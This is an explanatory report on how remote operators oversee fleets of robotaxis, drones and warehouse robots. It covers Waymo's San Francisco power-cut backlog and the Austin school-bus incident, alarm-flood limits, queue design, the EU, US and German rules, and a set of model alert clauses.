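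Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo said at a city hearing in March 2026 that the surge in requests from cars had also delayed answers on this line.

It is unclear how much of the delay came from having too few agents. Waymo later reported about 70 agents on duty for its whole fleet. If all 70 had been free to help in San Francisco and had taken 30 seconds per answer, they could have handled 8,400 requests an hour, or about ten from each of the 829 cars. So either far fewer agents were available, answers took much longer, or the system managed the queue badly.

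Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor methods for sorting and assigning requests can cause spiralling delays, worse than those a staff shortage alone would cause. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. When that happens, answering the second car in line achieves nothing until the first one moves, so software that treats every car as independent wastes some of the operators' time.

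### What Waymo, its critics and regulators did next

Waymo told the commission that its staff now get an internal alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, and that they can now mark a whole region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. At the city hearing, the company also mentioned a new system for ranking operational problems by priority.

The internal alert should help, since 55 minutes passed between the surge and the suspension of service. But an alert only starts the response, and in the invented fleet half the vehicles would stop within five minutes. Marking the region is probably more important because it prevents the cars' requests for confirmation, but it also means that more cars cross dark junctions without a human check. Waymo's 7,000 crossings that day suggest that cars can usually do so, though the company hasn't said how many of those crossings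 involved a confirmation.

Critics wanted regulation as well as a software update. Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University who co-wrote Gao and colleagues' paper, said in a Cyprus Mail article that the US government should regulate remote operations and make sure companies have backup capacity for catastrophic failures. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University said regulators should demand proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake. Both want additional permit requirements for fleets above a certain size. In Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*, Koopman called the event an "operational management failure", blaming the handling of the surge rather than the cars' driving. San Francisco asked the state to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size, and exercises to test them.

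California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, after more than a year and a half of work that began before the power cut. The DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company to describe how it assigns requests and decides how many agents it needs, but sets no minimum number. The DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8 Regulations* extends this requirement to commercial services. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, had complained that the draft set no staff-to-vehicle ratio for remote driving.

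Since July 2026, companies have also had to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds and direct their cars away from an emergency area within two minutes of a message. The 30-second limit directly addresses delays like the 53-minute call, but a company could meet it by reserving staff for the hotline while its cars still waited for answers.

The new reporting duty has a similar gap. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), companies must report cars that get stuck in a traffic lane, and say whether several were stuck at once, but a car counts only if somebody has to retrieve or drive it. In San Francisco, that would have covered at most the 63 cars that Waymo had to retrieve, and none of the roughly 1,530 stops that ended when a car drove on. The utilities commission collects data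 on stops of two minutes or more, but Waymo treats its regular reports as confidential.

The DMV can now also limit a company's fleet size, area and speed (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Waymo has kept growing, and in August 2026 the utilities commission allowed it to expand to Sacramento and San Diego (Engadget, *Waymo receives permission to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego*, 2026). In November the DMV barred Waymo's cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard", though because of other incidents (Kelety, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026).

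### A request that got the wrong answer

Remote agents need to answer requests correctly as well as quickly. On 12 January 2026, at about 7:55 a.m., a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. According to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus illegally, four before the Waymo car and one after, but there were no crashes.

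The NTSB doesn't give the response time, but the human agent answered while the bus was still loading, so the delay was short. The car had correctly stopped, and the agent's answer then led it to commit a violation. The investigation is still open, and the NTSB's account doesn't explain why the agent said no or what they could see.

Waymo had recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 because of similar incidents, and School Bus Fleet reports that Austin's school district counted at least 19 of them. Most of the public information about these incidents doesn't show whether an agent was involved.

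The question's design probably matters as much as the agent's care. One click was enough for either answer, even though a wrong "no" could have killed a child and a wrong "yes" would only have delayed the car by a minute. A safer design would ask a second agent before releasing the car, offer "can't tell" as an answer, and keep the car stopped if its cameras still show flashing lights. Second opinions take time, so companies should reserve them for the few kinds of question where an error could do severe harm.

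If one answer in a thousand is wrong, the hypothetical fleet gets about 12 wrong answers a day in normal operation. Pressure to clear a queue would probably raise the error rate, so a company that measures only response time may be encouraging rushed, less accurate answers.

### Alarm limits from process plants

Chemical plants and refineries have long had a similar problem, and their alarm standard, ISA-18.2, gives rough limits for each operator. An average of about one alarm every ten minutes is very likely acceptable, and about two every ten minutes is the most an operator can manage. An alarm flood starts when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes. A plant should be in flood less than about 1 percent of the time.

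These limits apply only partly to robot fleets. In the invented fleet, each operator answers about 14 requests every ten minutes on a normal day. By the plant standard this is a permanent flood, yet the operators are free almost a third of the time. A plant alarm can require the operator to work out why a pressure is rising and adjust several valves, while a robotaxi's request may only require looking at a picture. But two robot alerts in ten minutes are too many for one operator if each takes six minutes to resolve.

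A count per operator can also hide a crisis. During the invented power cut, each operator's rate rises only from 14 to 20 questions in ten minutes, because nobody can answer more than that, while 428 vehicles stand still. Fleets should therefore set limits on how busy the operators are and how long requests wait:

share of time busy = requests per hour × seconds per request ÷ (3,600 × operators)

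The plant limits are more useful for alerts about unexpected faults, which the operator has to diagnose. In a warehouse with 200 carriers, more than ten such alerts in ten minutes would be a sensible sign that a single operator needs help.

### Reducing the number of messages

There are several ways to shorten a queue, and in the invented power cut they differ greatly in effect:

| Change | Vehicles moving |
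|---|---|
| None | 72 |
| 12 operators instead of six | 144 |
| 15 seconds per answer instead of 30 | 144 |
| 2 questions an hour per vehicle instead of 10 | 360 |
| All three together | About 495 |

Reducing the number of questions helps most. Doubling the staff still leaves most of the fleet stuck, and the company would need about 40 operators to keep up with ten questions an hour by staffing alone.

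Software can group messages by cause, as a central monitor can do with position errors. Requests from 20 cars about the same junction with failed traffic lights could appear as a single item with a count of 20. However, a group may include a case that differs from the others. During the San Francisco power cut, police officers directed traffic by hand at some junctions. If the software adds a request from such a junction to the group "dark signal", the operator may never see the officer.

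Software can also suppress alerts caused by a known fault. If a Wi-Fi access point in the warehouse's north hall fails, for example, the software can hold back the 60 alerts about carriers that have lost contact. But one of those carriers may have caught fire in the meantime, and the operator could not tell it from the others because none of them can report.

Suppression is safer when the software holds back only the messages that the known fault would produce, from the robots it affects, and shows how many it is holding. A smoke alarm from the north hall should still get through. Suppression should also end at a set time or when the fault ends, whichever comes first. If the access point returns and only 59 of the 60 carriers reconnect, the operator should immediately get an alert about the one still offline.

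### Which request should come first?

Answering requests in order of arrival gives a car blocking an ambulance the same priority as a car parked at the kerb with a request about its next trip. Shortest job first, a rule from queueing theory, minimises the average wait. If three requests take 10, 30 and 120 seconds, answering them from shortest to longest gives an average wait of 17 seconds, compared with 90 seconds in the reverse order.

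Two experiments tested whether software should choose the order in which an operator handles alerts. In the first, Chien and colleagues' search with six robots, stuck robots waited about 20 percent longer when the operator saw one alarm at a time, in order of arrival, than when the operator saw the full panel. Showing single alarms was not significantly better than showing none. Lewis and colleagues had expected single alarms to work as well as the full panel because all the faults were equally difficult.

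In the second experiment, another 30 people each supervised eight robots that could develop four kinds of fault: a stuck robot, delayed controls, a frozen camera image and a frozen position on the map. The researchers had measured typical repair times beforehand, so the software could present the fault with the shortest repair time first.

| | All alarms | One at a time, in order of arrival | One at a time, shortest first |
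|---|---|---|---|
| Faults resolved | 17.8 | 15.7 | 17 |
| Victims seen by a camera but not marked | 15 | 11 | 13 |
| False or duplicate victim marks | 1.1 | 2 | 1.2 |

The number of victims found did not differ significantly. Shortest-first ordering led to clearly fewer false marks than order of arrival, but not clearly fewer missed victims. People using it did not resolve more faults than those with the full panel, although in theory they should have. People who saw all the alarms could choose a robot near the last one they had handled or one with a familiar fault, which probably saved them time. They also reported more frustration, and choosing a robot may have distracted them from searching for victims.

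A reasonable compromise is to show the operator the whole queue with a recommended next request, and let them choose another. The recommendation should take harm into account as well as length, because always handling the shortest request first can leave a long, dangerous one waiting indefinitely. One simple method is to divide the estimated harm per minute of delay by the time the request takes to handle, and recommend the request with the highest result. If a car blocking an ambulance does 50 times as much harm per minute as a car at the kerb, it should come first even if it takes 12 times as long to move.

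Software ranks requests using the information it has, which may be incomplete. A car may not detect an ambulance behind it, so a call from a dispatcher should move that car to the top of the queue. Requests should also rise gradually as they age, so that a low-priority robot doesn't wait indefinitely.

### Sharing the work among several operators

Companies can assign each operator a fixed set of robots or have all operators serve a shared queue. In theory, the shared queue is much faster. In the invented fleet, the average wait for an operator on a normal day is about five seconds with a shared queue. It would be nearly a minute if each operator had their own 83 or so vehicles, because one operator could have four questions waiting while another had none.

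Gao and colleagues had 48 people, in teams of two, search for victims with 24 simulated robots. In half of the teams, each person controlled 12 robots, and in the other half both people could control all 24. The two arrangements did not differ significantly in the number of victims found, missed or wrongly marked. People in teams that shared the robots reported a lower workload, and the busier member benefited most. These teams also talked more, averaging 178 seconds per session compared with 53, and those that talked more made fewer errors.

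The experiment also tested prompts to switch robots. After 30 seconds on one robot, the participant heard a beep and saw a message suggesting another. In a stricter version, the software switched to a random robot five seconds later. Neither version changed the number of victims found. In teams with separate robots, the average time between a victim coming into view and being marked was 103 seconds without prompts, 88 with the suggestion and 129 with forced switching. The researchers think forced switching slowed people down because it interrupted them and they had to reorient themselves. The result favours suggesting a switch over forcing one, although random switching is a crude method and switching to the most urgent request might work better.

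A shared queue helps when some operators are free. When the whole fleet needs help at once, every operator is busy and sharing adds no capacity, so the company needs surge staff who can start within minutes. That rules out calling people in from home. Supervisors, trainers and agents for other cities are more realistic, provided the power cut has not reached them too. They need training in advance, and California's rules allow only agents trained and certified for a type of request to answer it.

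Calling in help also changes how many robots each person watches. Hunt and colleagues had 34 people watch seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones, name the colour of one that vanished, and rate their workload. After a small increase in the number of drones, people rated their workload the same as or lower than when the number had stayed constant. After a small decrease, they rated it the same or higher, as if they still felt the earlier strain. With changes of eight or more drones, these differences in rated workload faded, but people became less accurate after an increase and more accurate after a decrease.

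This gives some support for handing over robots a few at a time and for not assuming that an operator has recovered as soon as the surge ends. The researchers also suggest using large changes to "shock" operators out of the lingering workload, which seems premature for a safety-critical job. The task involved only watching, whereas real operators would spend more time making decisions.

### One answer for many robots

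If an operator could send one answer to eight vehicles with the same question, six operators could answer 5,760 questions an hour, more than the hypothetical fleet could send. Waymo's new way of marking a region with a power outage goes further by giving cars many answers before they send the questions.

A wrong shared answer also affects many robots. If an agent could have told every car in Austin that buses of a certain type had no active signals, the mistake would have spread through the city. Each shared answer should therefore apply only to a stated question, area and time, such as "treat dark signals in this district as four-way stops until 20:00". Each robot should check that the answer fits what its own sensors show and ask separately if it doesn't, for example when a police officer is standing in the junction. The company could also try the answer on a few vehicles first, if the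 others can safely wait.

### What robots should do when nobody answers

Robots also need a safe way to wait for a human's answer. One car can reasonably stop at a junction for ten seconds, but 400 cars stopped at junctions for half an hour can block a city's ambulances. Smith writes that if a car pauses in an active lane in a way a human driver would not, it arguably does not deserve its official classification as a highly automated vehicle.

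It would be better to limit how long a car waits for an answer. After a minute, for example, it could turn onto a quieter street or pull over where it blocks nobody. The control station should also limit how quickly new questions arrive by keeping parked cars parked and sending moving ones around the affected area. Suspending passenger trips is not enough alone. Reports in San Francisco peaked after Waymo suspended them, presumably because many cars were still stuck and others had to cross dark junctions on their way back.

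This response has its own common-cause problem, since hundreds of cars may need the same few parking spaces. The company has to plan where they can go and test the plan with the number of vehicles it operates. The cars should also cancel requests that no longer apply. When the traffic lights come back on, a car waiting for help with a dark signal can detect the green light and drive on, which would remove most of the hour-long backlog in the invented fleet.

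## What standards and laws require today

Rules vary in what they require robots to report to the operator, and which rules apply depends mainly on whether the robots work on private premises, fly or use public roads. In California, robotaxi companies must answer an emergency official within 30 seconds, but that limit does not apply when a car requests help.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

From 20 January 2027, a warehouse carrier sold in the European Union will generally have to be able to alert the person overseeing it. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, sets this requirement. It replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on that date, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article from EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks. Some older guides give 14 January, but the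 consultancy IBF Solutions notes that the EU corrected the date.

The duty falls on the manufacturer, and a company that builds carriers for its own warehouse counts as one. The regulation does not cover aircraft, ordinary road vehicles or machines specially designed for the military or police, so it excludes drone shows and robotaxis.

Autonomous mobile machinery must, "where relevant", have a supervisory function. The regulation defines this as remote, non-permanent surveillance through a device that receives information or alerts and gives limited orders. The main requirements are:

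- The information must alert the supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations, present or impending, that require the supervisor to intervene.
- While the function is active, the supervisor must be able to get a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning.
- The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. Even this is possible only if the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices work.
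- If the function is not active, the machine must not be able to operate.

Carrier 117's worn brakes would clearly fall under the first requirement because they are dangerous and someone has to take the carrier out of service. Noting the wear in Friday's maintenance log would not satisfy the requirement. A carrier that drives itself to a free charger needs no alert, since nobody has to intervene. Process engineers use much the same test when they choose alarms.

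The word "impending" means that some alerts must come before a limit is passed. "Unforeseen" is harder to comply with, because nobody can write a specific rule for a situation they did not foresee. The best a manufacturer can do is probably to use general detectors, such as one that reports any carrier that has made no progress for a minute.

The regulation sets no time limit for the alert, so if carrier 117 reports a brake problem two minutes late, the delay does not exceed any stated limit. An authority could still argue that alerting the supervisor too late to intervene defeats the purpose of the duty, but it would have to argue this separately for each hazard.

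It also does not set a maximum number of machines per supervisor. The supervision rules refer to "the machinery", which can mean a single carrier or several machines arranged and controlled so that they work as an integral whole. If a manufacturer sells 200 carriers and their fleet control as one system, the whole fleet may count as machinery, and the system might then have to report when two carriers block each other. This is less clear when the carriers and the fleet control come from different companies, as the VDA 5050 message format allows.

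The rule about seeing the working area could slow down a large fleet. Suppose 60 carriers stop in the north hall and the operator needs ten seconds to check a camera view before restarting each one. Restarting them all would take ten minutes, unless one view covers several carriers.

### What the regulation requires when supervision fails

The ban on operating without an active supervisory function could also cover a lost connection, but the regulation does not define "active". If the function is active only when alerts can reach the supervisor, the carriers must stop when the control station freezes. If it is active whenever someone has switched it on, they could keep driving. The first reading makes more sense because a frozen control station can't alert anyone, but the manufacturer would still have to decide how many seconds without contact count as inactive.

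European Union rules require remote-controlled machinery to stop automatically if it detects no validation signal within a specified time. Autonomous machinery must instead work in a protected enclosed zone, detect people and obstacles, or both. Its control system must also perform the safety functions by itself, even when a supervisor gives the orders. A manufacturer therefore can't rely on an operator to stop the machine instead of fitting obstacle sensors.

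Another rule requires that, where safety depends on a warning device, people can check that it works and the operator can tell when it has failed. If this rule applied to the whole alert channel, it would answer Bainbridge's question about who notices when the alarm system stops working. But the neighbouring rules concern horns, lights and signs on the machine, so it is uncertain whether this one covers a banner on a remote screen.

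Manufacturers show compliance through a conformity assessment and then attach the CE mark. They can assess many machines themselves, but an outside body must take part for some categories, including machines in which a self-evolving machine-learning system ensures a safety function.

### What the EU AI Act adds

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The text, which the Commission publishes as European Commission's *Article 14*, lists what those people must be able to do:

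- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it so that they can detect and deal with anomalies
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much
- interpret that output correctly, and disregard or reverse it
- intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar

Article 14 doesn't mention alerts, deadlines or how many systems one person may oversee. Taken alone, the first item could allow a person to watch a screen and find the anomalies unaided. But oversight measures must also match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. A regulator could reasonably argue that nobody can effectively oversee 500 robots without alerts, even if one person could oversee a single robot without them.

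The stop requirement is harder to meet than it looks, because halting in a safe state may require a different action in each phase of a mission, as it would have in Melbourne.

### Why Article 14 will not apply directly to most robot fleets

In July 2026 the European Union amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the Act's list of product laws, Annex I. High-risk systems in products under Section A have to meet Article 14 directly. For products under Section B, most of the Act does not apply, and the product's own law is supposed to bring in similar requirements.

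Drones were already in Section B, and motor vehicles are there too. The drone entry, as the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces it, covers unmanned aircraft and the "equipment to control them remotely", so it includes control stations. Article 14 will therefore not directly bind the makers of typical warehouse carriers, delivery drones or robotaxis, at least under the Act's product rules.

The Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect those of the AI Act, including human oversight, as well as the Act's rules on keeping logs and reporting serious incidents. These additions must apply by 2 August 2028. For aviation, the Omnibus only requires the Commission to take the AI Act's requirements into account when it adopts certain new rules, which gives it more room to leave something out. EUROGIP cautions that the effect on machinery will depend on what the Commission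 writes.

Article 14 itself will apply to Section A products from 2 August 2028. These include medical devices and equipment for explosive atmospheres, so a team of refinery inspection robots might be covered. It will apply earlier, from 2 December 2027, to uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification. If a security drone's software identifies a person from a video image, two qualified people will generally have to confirm the match before anyone acts on it. Law enforcement and border control can be exempt from this double check.

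### Which robots count as high-risk

According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a regulated product brings its AI under the high-risk rules only if the AI is the product itself or a safety component of it, and the product needs a conformity assessment by an outside body. The Commission published the draft for comment in May 2026, before the Omnibus became law.

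An AI system can become a safety component in two ways, one of which is that its provider intends it to prevent or reduce a danger. The Commission's examples resemble several parts of an alert channel: detecting abnormal behaviour, detecting wear in safety-related parts, supervising another safety function and triggering a safe stop. An AI system that detected the worn brakes on carrier 117 would qualify. A fixed formula for the stopping distance probably would not, because it is unlikely to count as AI.

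An AI system is also a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property. For example, a system that assigns tasks to the carriers to save time is a safety component if a bad assignment could make two of them collide. It is not one if the carriers' own sensors would reliably prevent the collision and the only result would be a late order. Failures include missed detections, false alarms and late outputs, so software that uses AI to suppress duplicate alerts could also qualify if it might hide an important alert.

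The second condition excludes many robots. If a manufacturer can assess a carrier without an outside body, the carrier does not count as high-risk under the product rules, even if its AI affects safety. A company with a fleet of such carriers may never have to meet the new oversight requirements, though the Machinery Regulation's duty to alert the supervisor would still apply.

Manufacturers also lack standards that would make the general duties testable. The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, have drafted one, prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight. The European Union cited the late arrival of standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* likewise explains that companies were meant to have standards and guidance before the requirements took effect. Machinery makers may use standards adopted under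 the AI Act until machinery-specific ones exist.

### Drones

European product law for drones contains some of the most specific alert requirements. Under Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/945, drones in classes C1 to C3 must warn the pilot when the battery of the drone or its control station runs low, early enough for the pilot to land safely. The requirement is based on the time the pilot needs rather than a fixed battery percentage, since a 20 percent charge may be enough to land a drone directly overhead but not one two kilometres away in a headwind.

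Class C5, which covers flights within the pilot's sight over ground closed to bystanders, also requires two alerts about the radio link. The pilot must get one when the link is likely to fail or become too poor for safe flight, and another when it is lost. The first is useful because the pilot can still send a command when it arrives.

These rules are for individual drones with a class mark. A company that wants one pilot to fly many drones usually needs an authorisation from its national aviation authority, and the drones may not need a class mark. The company assesses the risk with a method called SORA and has to meet a set of safety objectives, one of which is that the control station must present information clearly, without confusing or tiring the crew or contributing to their errors. For low-risk flights the company's own declaration may be enough, while riskier flights need stronger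 evidence. The authority can therefore ask about group alerts, but it has to raise the subject itself.

Australia also requires pilots to get approval from its Civil Aviation Safety Authority before controlling several drones at once. This kind of approval mainly governs the pilot and the operating company. After the Melbourne accident, the ATSB could recommend that Damoda add a wind alert but had no power to order one.

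In the United States, a person needs a waiver under the FAA's current Part 107 rules to fly several small drones at once, and the FAA can attach conditions to it. The pilot must check the control link before flight and report certain accidents to the FAA within ten days.

The FAA's proposed Part 108 rules, published on 7 August 2025, would cover routine drone flights beyond the pilot's line of sight. They would replace the traditional pilot with an operations supervisor, who is responsible for the company's flights, and flight coordinators, who oversee highly automated aircraft. This suits one person overseeing many drones much better than Part 107 does.

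The FAA's proposed rule for drone flights beyond visual line of sight would require operating companies to set up training, keep detailed records and make sure that staff are qualified and fit for duty, according to DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025). Knobbe Martens' *Proposed FAA rule to allow drone operations beyond visual line of sight* explains that companies that obtain a certificate could fly larger fleets but would need further safety procedures. They would also have to follow the manufacturer's instructions. If these include a wind limit, a company could break the rule because nobody noticed that the wind had passed the limit, which gives companies a reason to buy a system with an alert.

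Under the proposal, crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position would also generally have to give way to these drones, except near airports, in busy airspace and over the most densely populated areas. A flight coordinator would therefore need to know at once when an approaching aircraft has priority. In January 2026 the FAA reopened the proposal for comments, mainly on right of way and on how drones detect and avoid other aircraft, according to Crowell & Moring's *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (2026).

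The FAA sent the final rule for regulatory review on 10 July and has until 7 December 2026 to issue it, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. It missed an earlier deadline of 2 April, which DLA Piper derived from an executive order. Harrison (2026) reported in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* that the rule's content was not public when it went to review. A company designing a control station now should therefore treat the proposal's staffing and information rules as provisional.

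### Driverless road vehicles

Germany has unusually detailed rules on communication between a driverless vehicle and its remote overseer. A 2021 amendment to its Road Traffic Act created the role of technical supervisor, a person who can deactivate a vehicle and approve manoeuvres. The Act requires that the vehicle be able to drive without constant monitoring by this person.

The vehicle and the supervisor have matching duties:

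| Situation | The vehicle must | The technical supervisor must |
|---|---|---|
| It could continue only by breaking a traffic rule | Stop safely, propose a manoeuvre and send data for judging it | Assess the proposal and, if appropriate, approve it |
| A function is impaired | Report this immediately | Assess the vehicle's status and take any steps needed for road safety |
| Deactivation is necessary | Signal this with enough time to spare | Deactivate the driving function immediately |
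| The radio link breaks | Put itself into a state of minimal risk | Contact any passengers immediately once the vehicle is in that state |

Signals to the supervisor must be visible, audible or otherwise perceptible. The vehicle must also check any manoeuvre the supervisor orders and refuse it if it would endanger people. In the Austin case, such a check might have kept the Waymo car behind the school bus's stop arms after the agent answered "No", provided its software recognised the danger.

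The Act uses "immediately" and "enough time" rather than numbers, and it sets no maximum number of vehicles per supervisor. "Immediately" becomes hard to apply when 70 vehicles report to one person at once. The manufacturer needs an operating permit from the Federal Motor Transport Authority, and the state authority must approve the area where the vehicles drive. The vehicle's keeper must also store data, including when the supervisor approved manoeuvres and connection details such as delay. Investigators could use this data to measure how long requests waited.

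California's rules, covered above, let each company decide its own staffing. Their time limits protect emergency crews, so a company can leave its own cars waiting for half an hour without violating those limits.

UN Regulation No. 157 sets time limits for cars that keep themselves in lane while a driver sits at the wheel. If the car asks the driver to take over and the driver does not respond, it must strengthen the request within four seconds. It must normally wait at least ten seconds from the start of the request before beginning an emergency stop. Car makers prove compliance to a type-approval authority before sale.

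Regulators could set these numbers because they know that the driver receiving the alert is in the seat and has one car to attend to. A remote operator may be helping another car or waiting for a video image to load, so ten seconds may not be enough. Regulation No. 157 does not cover cars without a driver on board. For those, the UN's vehicle forum has developed a separate regulation on automated driving systems, which relies heavily on a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough.

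### Alarm management and robot safety standards

Standards are voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a contract makes them binding. The two alarm standards for process plants, ISA-18.2 and its international counterpart IEC 62682, come closest to covering the whole alert channel. They apply to every stage of an alarm's life, from the decision to have it through design, operation, maintenance and audits, and they require someone to manage any change. If the fleet's builder had used this approach, the new error code from carrier 117 would have needed an entry in the fleet control table before the manufacturer released the update.

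These standards let the team set the response time for each alarm, which also suits a fleet whose hazards develop over anything from two seconds to 20 minutes. They are written for plants where one operator oversees many pumps and valves, so they are already designed for one person overseeing many machines. But pumps stay in place and rarely lose their connection, so a team would have to add rules for robot position, movement and lost radio contact.

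Robot safety standards focus mainly on protecting people close to the machine, for example by detecting them, limiting speed and stopping reliably. ISO 10218:2025 covers industrial robots and the cells in which they work, and ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks such as warehouse carriers. ISO 3691-4 matters for alerting because the automatic stop it calls for usually creates the event the operator must deal with. A truck can meet the standard by stopping for a person in its path, but the purchaser still needs to specify how the operator learns that the truck is blocking an aisle.

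### The rules compared

| Rule | Who must comply | What must reach a person | How soon | Several machines per person | How compliance is shown | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Manufacturer | Unforeseen or dangerous situations that need intervention | No time given | No limit; a fleet may count as one assembly | Conformity assessment, CE mark | From 20 January 2027 |
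| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Provider | Enough to monitor the system and detect anomalies | No time given | No limit | Conformity assessment | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028; for most robots only through other laws |
| EU drone classes | Manufacturer | Low battery; in class C5 also a failing or lost link | Battery: in time to land safely | Usually by individual authorisation | Conformity assessment, class mark | Now |
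| US Part 107 | Pilot | Depends on the waiver | Depends on the waiver | Only with a waiver | Waiver and its conditions | Now; final Part 108 rule due by 7 December 2026 |
| German Road Traffic Act | Manufacturer, keeper and technical supervisor | Impaired functions, proposed manoeuvres, need to deactivate | "Immediately" or with enough time to spare | No limit | Operating permit and approved area | Since 2021 |
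| California DMV rules | Operating company | Calls from emergency officials; requests from cars | 30 seconds for officials | Company must explain its staffing | Permit | Since 2026 |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Car maker | Request to take over | Normally 10 seconds before an automatic stop | No, one driver per car | Type approval | Since 2021 |
| ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 | Anyone bound by contract or regulator | Abnormal conditions that need a timely response | Set for each alarm | Yes, in process plants | Records and audits | Voluntary |

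In the table, only the UN regulation sets a time in seconds for a machine's alert to the person who must respond. The German and European drone rules link the alert to the time that person needs. The Machinery Regulation and Article 14 leave the manufacturer to work out a response time budget and don't specify what margin is enough, so one manufacturer could choose five seconds and another five minutes for the same fault, and both could claim to comply.

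The rules also do little about many alerts arriving at once. If ten carriers slip on a wet floor, ten separate alerts could satisfy the Machinery Regulation, although the operator needs one message about the hall. The German duties have the same problem because they apply to each vehicle. Class C5's two link alerts work well for one drone, but if each of the 400 or so Melbourne drones that lost their link had produced both, the pilot would have received about 800 alerts. California requires companies to tell the DMV whether several cars were stuck at the same time, but they report this afterwards, so it does not help the agent during the event.

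Standards and laws cover lost links unevenly. Germany requires the vehicle to make itself safe, and class C5 requires an alert to the pilot. The Machinery Regulation probably requires an autonomous carrier to stop when supervision fails, but it does not explicitly require telling the supervisor which carriers have lost their link. Article 14 does not mention the link.

Splitting responsibility for the alert channel between companies can also leave gaps. Germany regulates both the vehicle that sends a signal and the person who must act on it. The Machinery Regulation mostly binds manufacturers, but the warehouse decides how many carriers one operator oversees and whether that operator has other work. A carrier could therefore send every alert the law requires to a control room where nobody has time to read them.

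## Writing an alert requirement and testing whether it is met

A purchaser who wants an alert has to write a requirement that a readout alone would not meet. Damoda's control station in Melbourne, for example, would arguably have met a requirement that "the operator shall be informed if the wind exceeds the safe limit", because the wind speed was on the screen.

Many existing requirements are no more precise. One of the 361 that Mavridou and colleagues collected is that a system must "provide enough information about the developing event so that the operator can intervene effectively". The supplier and the purchaser could disagree in good faith about what is "enough". Another, from US aviation rules, calls for "timely" signals through at least two senses. A tester can count the senses but needs a time limit to judge whether a signal is timely.

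### The parts of a testable clause

A clause that a system can pass or fail needs six parts. For wind at a drone show, they could look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Condition | At least five drones estimate a wind above 8 m/s for 5 seconds |
| Largest delay | 6 seconds from the moment the fifth estimate passes 8 m/s until both crew members can see and hear the alert |
| Evidence shown | Wind speed, limit, age of the measurement, number of drones out of position |
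| Expected action | The pilot holds the whole swarm |
| If nobody responds | The swarm stays above the launch area instead of moving off |
| Record kept | Wind estimates, alert, screen contents, acknowledgements and commands, all with times |

Requiring five drones prevents one damaged propeller from stopping the show. The 6 seconds cover detection and transmission, as in the response time budget calculated earlier. If the alert took 20 seconds, the crew would have 24 seconds instead of 38.

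The clause also has to define when timing starts and stops. If timing starts when the software reports the exceedance, the supplier can pass with a slow detector. If it stops when the drone sends the message, the supplier can pass even if the message never reaches the screen.

### Seven model clauses

The following clauses are an original synthesis. No law or standard contains them in this form, and nobody has tested them as a set. The numbers are examples for the warehouse with 200 carriers. "Hazard list" means the purchaser's table of conditions, consequences, actions and available times.

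1. For every safety-critical limit in the hazard list, the control station shall present an alert within the listed time, measured from the moment the value passes the limit. The alert shall show the value, the limit, the age of the measurement, the place and the expected action.
   Reason: the Melbourne crew missed a number that was on their screen.

2. When ten carriers in one hall report the same fault within a minute, the control station shall present one group alert within 5 seconds of the tenth report. It shall show how many carriers are affected, out of how many, and the cause if known. It shall sound again each time the number doubles.
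   Reason: hundreds of minor errors can have one dangerous cause.

3. When six expected messages in a row from a carrier fail to arrive, the control station shall show its status as "unknown" and present an alert within 1 second. It shall show "healthy" only if a recent message confirms that the relevant checks found nothing.
   Reason: a dead robot and a healthy one can be equally silent.

4. Alerts and requests shall take up no more than 70 percent of an operator's time in any ten minutes, and no request shall wait longer than 60 seconds. If either limit is passed, the system shall call a supervisor and stop giving carriers new tasks.
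   Reason: an overloaded operator will miss even a well-designed alert.

5. If the operator has not acted within the listed time, the system shall start the automatic safe response for that phase of the mission. Where none exists, it shall call a second person early enough for that person to act. Acknowledging an alert does not count as acting.
   Reason: the operator may be away, busy or mistaken.

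6. Before software that adds, changes or removes an alert goes live, every operator who will use it shall respond correctly to the changed alerts in a simulator.
   Reason: neither crew member in Melbourne knew about the new wind readout.

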